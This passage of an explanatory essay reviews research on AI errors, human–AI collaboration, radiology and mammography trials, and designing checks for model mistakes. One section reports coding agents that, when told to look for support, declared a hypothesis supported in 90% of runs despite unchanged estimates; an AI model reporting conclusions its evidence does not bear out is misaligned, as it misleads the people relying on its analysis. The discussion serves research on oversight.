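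Huang and colleagues trace much of the tail to one method. Many human teams calculated the relative change from each period to the next and took the average, often with daily data. On the two questions for which the paper lists these choices, about 60% of people used this method, while all the AI runs fitted a straight-line trend. Averaging relative changes can be misleading when a quantity fluctuates. A series that alternates between 100 and 50 has no trend, but its relative changes alternate between −50% and +100%, which average +25% a day. A realized spread can also be close to zero or negative, so a move from 0.01 to −0.99 counts as a fall of 10,000%. Scaling such figures up to a year makes them even larger.

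The paper argues that the method biases estimates downwards. In a blog post also titled *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld sums up the result as "You can tell it's AI. No left tail." His plot shows what people would have found if each team's choices had been matched to the nearest path in a fixed set of analyses, rather than the estimates they reported. For market efficiency, the lowest human estimate was −171% as reported but −157,963% after the matching. The estimates people reported for that trend did have a large tail, but it was on the positive side.

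### Human practice as a standard

Huang and colleagues define an AI error as a departure from the human distribution, and they acknowledge that this standard is debatable. They use the term "benevolent error" for cases where an AI run departs from the standard by doing better, because it avoids a biased method that many people use.

Nobody knows the true trends, so the experiment can measure scatter but not bias. At least four fifths of the AI estimates of the trend in clients' share of volume were about −3.7%. If the true figure is −3.7%, the AI was far more reliable than people, whose estimates mostly ran from −3.8% to −0.1%. If it is −3.3%, the human median, the AI runs resemble the biased set of estimates near 110, and more runs would not correct the error. Comparing the AI with the best human teams doesn't settle which figure is true, because only eight teams met all the quality criteria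 and a careful team can still be wrong.

O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, recommends separating clear mistakes, such as wrong units or broken code, from choices that are different but defensible. He also objects that the comparison sets many people against one model. People differ in skill, taste and training, while the AI runs differ only through random sampling, so some of the narrower spread in the AI answers comes from the comparison itself. A closer human equivalent to repeated runs of one model would be one judge who gives different sentences on different days. Huang and colleagues checked three other models and found similar choices, but all three came from OpenAI.

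Other studies of AI analysts from 2026 found plenty of disagreement:

| Study | AI analysts | What varied | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 158 runs | Sampling from one model | 164 teams, same data |
| Gao and Xiao | 150 agents | Sampling, two models | None on the same data |
| Bertran and colleagues | 4,946 runs | Sampling, four models, five personas | Published human results for one dataset |
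| Alizadeh and colleagues | 20 runs of each of two agents | Sampling, two models, prompts | 73 teams, same data |

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 study ten years of trades in an American share index fund. Unlike the agent in Huang and colleagues' study, these agents could explore the data. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. The average across all 150 is growth of about 1.8% a year, which matches neither measure. The agents had answered two different questions because the instructions didn't specify a measure, so there was no error for averaging to cancel.

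Gao and Xiao (2026) calculate in a later paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, that the choice between dollars and shares explains 95% of the variation in those estimates. Another single choice explains 88% of the variation for the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. For market efficiency, no single choice they list explains more than 17%. Some of the disagreement also depended on which model the agents used. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one statistic, and every Opus agent used another. A study with only one of these models would have found less disagreement.

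The agents then revised their work. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Seeing the five best-rated reports reduced it by 80–99% among agents that settled on the same type of measure, although the spread increased on two of the six questions. In #fincap, feedback reduced the spread among human teams by 47% over four stages. Of the 87 agents that had used the first efficiency statistic, 62 switched to the one in the top reports, and Gao and Xiao attribute most of the convergence to imitation. Convergence is an improvement only if the answers move towards the truth, and when the copied reports are wrong, imitation replaces scattered errors with a shared bias. Imitation also means that combining the answers of 150 agents provides little more information than the five reports they copied.

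*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) fixed the quantity that the agents had to estimate, which rules out the confusion between dollars and shares. The agents still disagreed, in some cases about whether an effect was positive or negative. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid, but the disagreement remained among those it accepted. The prompts explain some of it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents strongly encouraged to find support for it. The difference from the first group was much smaller for agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible. Because the researchers' instructions produced this spread, it can't be compared with the spread among human teams who all received neutral instructions.

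Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Huang and colleagues about the range of methods. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as people did, and Claude Code tried almost three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. But Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model that an agent ran, whereas Huang and colleagues took one estimate per question from each run. An agent that tries fifty models and reports a typical result can therefore look varied by the first measure and uniform by the second.

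The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams. For most individual topics, such as support for the unemployed, the estimates did not differ significantly. On a scale that combined all the topics, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction, which looks like a shared bias.

The study's largest effect was on the agents' conclusions. When the researchers told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. The agent had dropped the rule that linked its estimates to its verdict. Among the 73 human teams, too, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in stated conclusions. Pooling the estimates from the prompted Claude Code runs would therefore give much the same evidence as before,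 but a vote on their conclusions would overwhelmingly favour the hypothesis.

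## What the differences mean for designing systems

An organisation that uses AI often assigns one person and one model to the same task, and it needs a rule for cases where they disagree. How much more accurate the pair can be than either alone depends on how many errors they share and on who settles the disagreements.

Take a person and a model who judge the same 100 yes-or-no items. Each gets 90 right, and they share four errors:

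| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 84 |
| Only the person right | 6 |
| Only the model right | 6 |
| Both wrong | 4 |

They disagree on 12 items. A perfect chooser would pick the right answer every time and leave only the four shared errors. Someone who tossed a coin would get about six of the 12 wrong, for a total of ten errors, which is no better than the person or the model alone. If c is the share of disagreements that the chooser settles correctly, the number of errors is

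4 + 12 × (1 − c)

so the pair gains only if c is above 50%.

The requirement is stricter when one of the two is weaker. Suppose the person gets only 80 right but still shares four errors with the model. The person makes 16 errors that the model avoids, and the model makes six that the person avoids, so they disagree on 22 items. Always following the model leaves ten errors. To do better, the chooser has to get more than 16 of the 22 disagreements (73%) right. In most human–AI experiments the person chooses, and here the person is the weaker judge.

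Disagreements are useful even if neither the person nor the model can settle them. In the first example, the two agree on 88 answers, of which 84 (95%) are right, while each is right on only half of the other 12. A specialist who reviewed just those 12 and got 90% of them right would reduce the total to about five errors.

### Combining judgements by confidence

When a person and a model disagree, one option is to follow whichever is more confident. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) say that gains are well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements. They cite *Bayesian modeling of human-AI complementarity* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2022).

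A simple rule of this kind multiplies odds. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, both judges are well calibrated and their errors are independent, then

combined odds = person's odds × model's odds

Suppose a person is 60% sure that a picture shows a dog, and a model is 90% sure that it shows a wolf. The odds of a dog are 3 to 2 for the person and 1 to 9 for the model. Multiplying them gives odds of 3 to 18, or a 14% probability of a dog, so the combined answer is "wolf". This method works only if the more confident answer is more often right, because the answer of a model that states 99% confidence in everything would prevail in nearly every disagreement, regardless of its accuracy.

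The rule also fails when the two judges share errors. If the person and the model from the first example are each 90% sure of every answer, multiplying their odds when they agree gives 81 to 1, or a 98.8% chance that they are right. At that rate, they would make about one error on the 88 items where they agree, but they make four. Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating two pieces of information as independent when both rest partly on the same evidence.

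### What experiments on human–AI pairs found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse newer studies, this time only of generative AI. The two analyses agree closely, though their studies hardly overlap:

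| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the stronger of the two, person or AI, working alone.

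The average conceals a large difference. In the 2024 analysis, pairs gained when people were better than the AI (+0.46) and lost when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They point to one study that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. Its results allow a rough estimate of how well people chose, on the assumption that their errors and the AI's were independent:

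| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Right choices when only one of the two was right | about 60% | about 86% |
| Right choices needed to match the better of the two | about 69% | about 61% |

In the hotel review task, people chose better than chance, but not well enough to match the AI. In the bird task, they needed fewer right choices to match it than in the hotel task, and they made many more. This supports the explanation, though two tasks are limited evidence.

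The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. Pairs showed an average loss on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and an average gain on tasks such as writing or making images (0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain itself could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence had no significant effect.

Part of the average loss may come from comparing the pair with whichever of the two, the person or the AI, scored higher in the experiment. When both are equally good, luck still puts one ahead, which raises the score the pair has to beat. The results also varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

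The 2026 analysis also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a different family of models audited the work, but the researchers acknowledge that different models may make similar errors.

Berger and colleagues think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave people the right answer after each case. Pairs gained 0.12 on average in experiments with such feedback and lost 0.17 in those without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

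The contrast was greater when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. This makes sense because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment varied only the feedback. Feedback may also not be enough, since many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still misjudged where their AI was strong after seeing dozens of results.

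### Radiologists who misweigh advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people combine their own judgement with a model's. They hired 180 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible disease and decided whether to treat or follow up. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the study used the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists as the answer key.

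The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the participants. Its predictions changed their estimates considerably but didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses got better when the AI's predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the participants' diagnoses.

More information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, because they can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared several models of how the radiologists might have misused the predictions. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Giving them too little weight would only have made the advice less useful, but treating them as independent can turn a right decision into a wrong one.

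For example, suppose that half of the patients with a certain kind of shadow have a disease, and that a doctor should order another test whenever the probability is above 20%. A radiologist looks at the shadow and estimates 30%. The AI also gives 30%, because it has picked up on the same features. Its prediction adds nothing, so the probability is still 30% and the test is the right choice. But a radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies the odds:

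3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, or about 16%

and skips the test. A radiologist who gave the AI only half the weight would multiply by the square root of 3/7 instead and arrive at 22%, which is still enough for the test. In this case, one bias partly makes up for the other.

The radiologists also took longer when they had the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice. The November 2025 version of the paper keeps this conclusion. According to the radiology society RSNA (2025), Rajpurkar, who worked on the study, later wrote an editorial with the physician Eric Topol arguing for a clear separation of roles.

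*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* sets out when advice should help in theory. In it, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) split the effect of advice into two parts:

effect of advice = value of the AI's information beyond what the person knows − loss from misusing it

Both depend on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If people treat the advice as independent of what they know, there are three possible patterns as the AI improves:

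- With low overlap, advice helps even when the AI is weak, and the pair does best until the AI becomes good enough to work alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse. A stronger one helps them, and a still stronger one should work alone.
- With high overlap, advice is never the best choice, and the task should pass directly from the person to the AI.

The AI working alone eventually does best in all three cases, but only because the theory assumes that people never learn to use advice better. The theory also assumes that the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, which holds if the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. Giving the AI in the X-ray experiment access to clinical histories would break that assumption and remove much of the radiologists' advantage.

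### Research teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested people and AI on finding errors. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team had seven hours to check a published social science study. The teams had to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, find coding errors, and propose two robustness checks (further tests of the findings). Some teams used no AI, and some used ChatGPT as they liked. People in the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the study, code or data themselves.

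| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT's help found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. They found slightly more minor ones, but that difference could be due to chance. AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms than the others. Their main problem was missed errors, which are harder for a supervisor to notice than false alarms.

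The experiment doesn't show why the assisted teams found fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people in the human-only teams may have tried harder, and that people in the assisted teams may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. The experiment used only 12 studies, so the result may also depend on the kinds of error in them.

The results for the AI-led teams are weak evidence about AI in 2026. The experiment took place between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and people had to pass files and code back and forth, whereas current agents can run code and correct it themselves. The loss of attention among assisted teams might well persist with newer models, because it concerns what people do when they have help, but testing this would require a new experiment.

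### Breast cancer screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial there, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images with the highest scores.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

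| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening women for cancer with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without significantly more false alarms.

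The trial mainly tested whether the AI arrangement would miss more cancers than double reading. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is below the limit of 1.20 set in advance, so the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but the result doesn't show that it was better.

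The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than double reading, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). That makes 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, though the two groups should have had nearly the same number. All 65 extra cancers raise the measured sensitivity, but some may reflect chance, and others may be cancers that double reading would have found at a later round or that would never have caused harm. However, more of the interval cancers in the double-reading group were invasive (89 against 75), which is some evidence of a real benefit.

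MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether people and AI together did better than either would alone. It does show that AI can help decide which images a second person should read, though it can't separate the effect of this sorting from that of the marks on the images. But the result fits a finding in *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, that results were better when people and AI divided the work.

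### Matching checks to errors

A check catches a particular kind of error, so its value depends on which errors the system makes and how often. A hospital guarding against tenfold doses needs a different check from a bank guarding against single wrong digits.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on plausible values | Distant errors, such as a tenfold dose | Near errors, and wrong answers within the limits |
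| Recalculation by another method | Plausible errors in the working | Wrong data, or the wrong question |
| Abstention at low confidence | Errors that come with doubt | Confident errors |
| Random samples of easy cases | Unexpected kinds of error that recur | Most individual errors, and rare ones |
| A second checker with different errors | Errors that only one of the two makes | Errors that both make |

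Checking that a value falls within plausible limits takes little effort and doesn't depend on whether a person or a model made the error. For example, 132, 238, 324 and 139 add up to 833, and rounding each number to the nearest ten first gives 830. A rule that rejects any answer more than 10% away from 830 would stop 633 but accept 823, which is also wrong. The limits have to suit the case. A single maximum dose for all children would have to be high enough for a teenager, so it would let through a tenfold overdose for a baby that a limit based on weight would catch.

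Recalculation can find the smaller errors if it doesn't repeat the faulty step. The pupil who answers 325 to 403 − 128 would get 325 again by repeating the subtraction, but adding 128 to 325 gives 453 instead of 403, which reveals the mistake. A model that has estimated a total without running code can run a short program to check it. Neither method helps if someone copied the wrong number at the start. Recalculation also wouldn't have helped the AI agents that disagreed about trading volume, because the dollar totals and the share counts could both be correct.

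Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low has little downside if the model is less confident on the items it gets wrong. On the Chinese nursing exam, however, abstention would have caught very few of GPT-4o's errors. Developers should therefore measure how many errors fall below the confidence threshold before relying on abstention.

Sampling easy cases matters when difficulty alignment is poor, because reviewers tend to look at the cases that seem hard to them. Suppose a model gets 2% of 10,000 easy cases wrong. A random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 200 errors, but it will include only about three on average, so it mainly serves as a warning. Reviewers then have to find out what the errors have in common and check all the cases of that kind.

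A second checker is most useful if it makes few of the same errors as the first. Two LLMs may be a poor choice because LLMs often give the same wrong answer. Two people can also share errors, or each can rely on the other to be careful. If possible, the second checker should decide before seeing the first answer, which could influence its judgement. Someone must then settle any disagreements, and a comparison of costs should include the time this takes.

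Adding checks helps less than it may seem to if they miss the same errors, as several checks did with the tenfold dose of dalteparin. The checks that take the most effort should go to the errors that would do the most harm, which needn't be the most distant or the most common ones. When a system can take an irreversible action, such as a payment or an injection, the check has to come before the action.

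### Making models err more like people

Schneier and Sanders call for new checks, and suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. This would irritate a person but not a model. Repetition removes only the errors that vary between attempts, though varying the wording may also expose some that depend on a particular phrase. Schneier and Sanders also think having a model check its own work can help to an extent, but warn that it may give a plausible explanation for an absurd answer.

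One proposal is to make models' mistakes more like people's, so that existing safeguards work better. Developers could do this by adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The adapted training would penalize mistakes more heavily when people find them hard to understand. However, raters can penalize only the mistakes they notice. If a convincing mistake gets a good rating, the training will encourage more like it.

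In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) take a different approach, which corrects a model's answers without retraining it. Their work, from May 2026, concerns image classifiers. They call an error human-like if the wrong label belongs to the same broad group as the right one, such as two breeds of cat. They call it non-human if it crosses between groups, such as a cat labelled as a dog, or a malignant growth labelled as benign. The method has three steps:

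1. A small model looks at the probabilities that the classifier gave to all the labels and predicts whether its answer is wrong.
2. If so, another small model predicts whether the error is human-like or non-human.
3. If it predicts a non-human error, the system switches to the most probable label in the other group. Otherwise, it keeps the original answer.

Suppose the classifier gives 40% to Persian cat, 35% to beagle and less to every other breed. If the small models predict a non-human error, the answer changes from Persian cat to beagle.

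| Images | Fewer non-human errors | Right group, after correction | Flagged answers that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 7.7% | about 91% | 62% |
| Skin growths | 34.1% | 90.4% | 66% |
| Prostate tissue | 12.6% | 92.1% | 49% |

For skin growths, judging from the figures, non-human errors fell from about 220 to 145 among 1,512 images. The share of exactly right labels also rose, from 79.2% to 83.5%. The method adds only about a tenth of a millisecond of processing time per image.

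The results are more informative about how severe the errors are than about whether they resemble people's errors. Dermatologists sometimes mistake a malignant growth for a benign one, and Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people may make some of the errors they call non-human. The total also doesn't distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm, which usually does less harm. The switch is simplest with two groups, because with ten the system would have to work out which of the other nine was right.

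Making errors more human-like could have a cost, because people may find such errors harder to spot. A reviewer will probably notice if a report on a cat describes a dog, but may accept the wrong breed. Suppose a model makes five absurd and five plausible errors, and a reviewer catches 90% of the absurd ones and 30% of the plausible ones. On average, four errors remain:

5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4

If reviewers catch nine in ten absurd errors but only three in ten plausible ones, training that turns ten absurd errors into plausible ones leaves seven uncaught instead of one. That is an improvement only if an uncaught absurd error does more than seven times as much harm as an uncaught plausible one. These catch rates are invented, and the threshold depends on them. Researchers could measure the real rates by planting absurd and plausible errors of equal severity in the same documents and counting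 how many of each kind reviewers find.

Human-like errors could also reduce what a person and a model gain from working together. In the first example, the person and the model each made ten errors, four of them on the same items, so choosing perfectly between their answers would leave four errors. If training made the model miss more of the same items as the person, so that they shared eight errors, it would leave eight.

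Some ways of being human-like are more useful than others. If a model were less confident when it was wrong, abstention would work better, even if its wrong answers didn't resemble people's. If its errors also fell mostly on questions that people find hard, reviewers would know where to look, but they would be less able to correct those errors and would need more time, better tools or a specialist. Almost anyone can correct errors on easy questions, but few people think to check for them.
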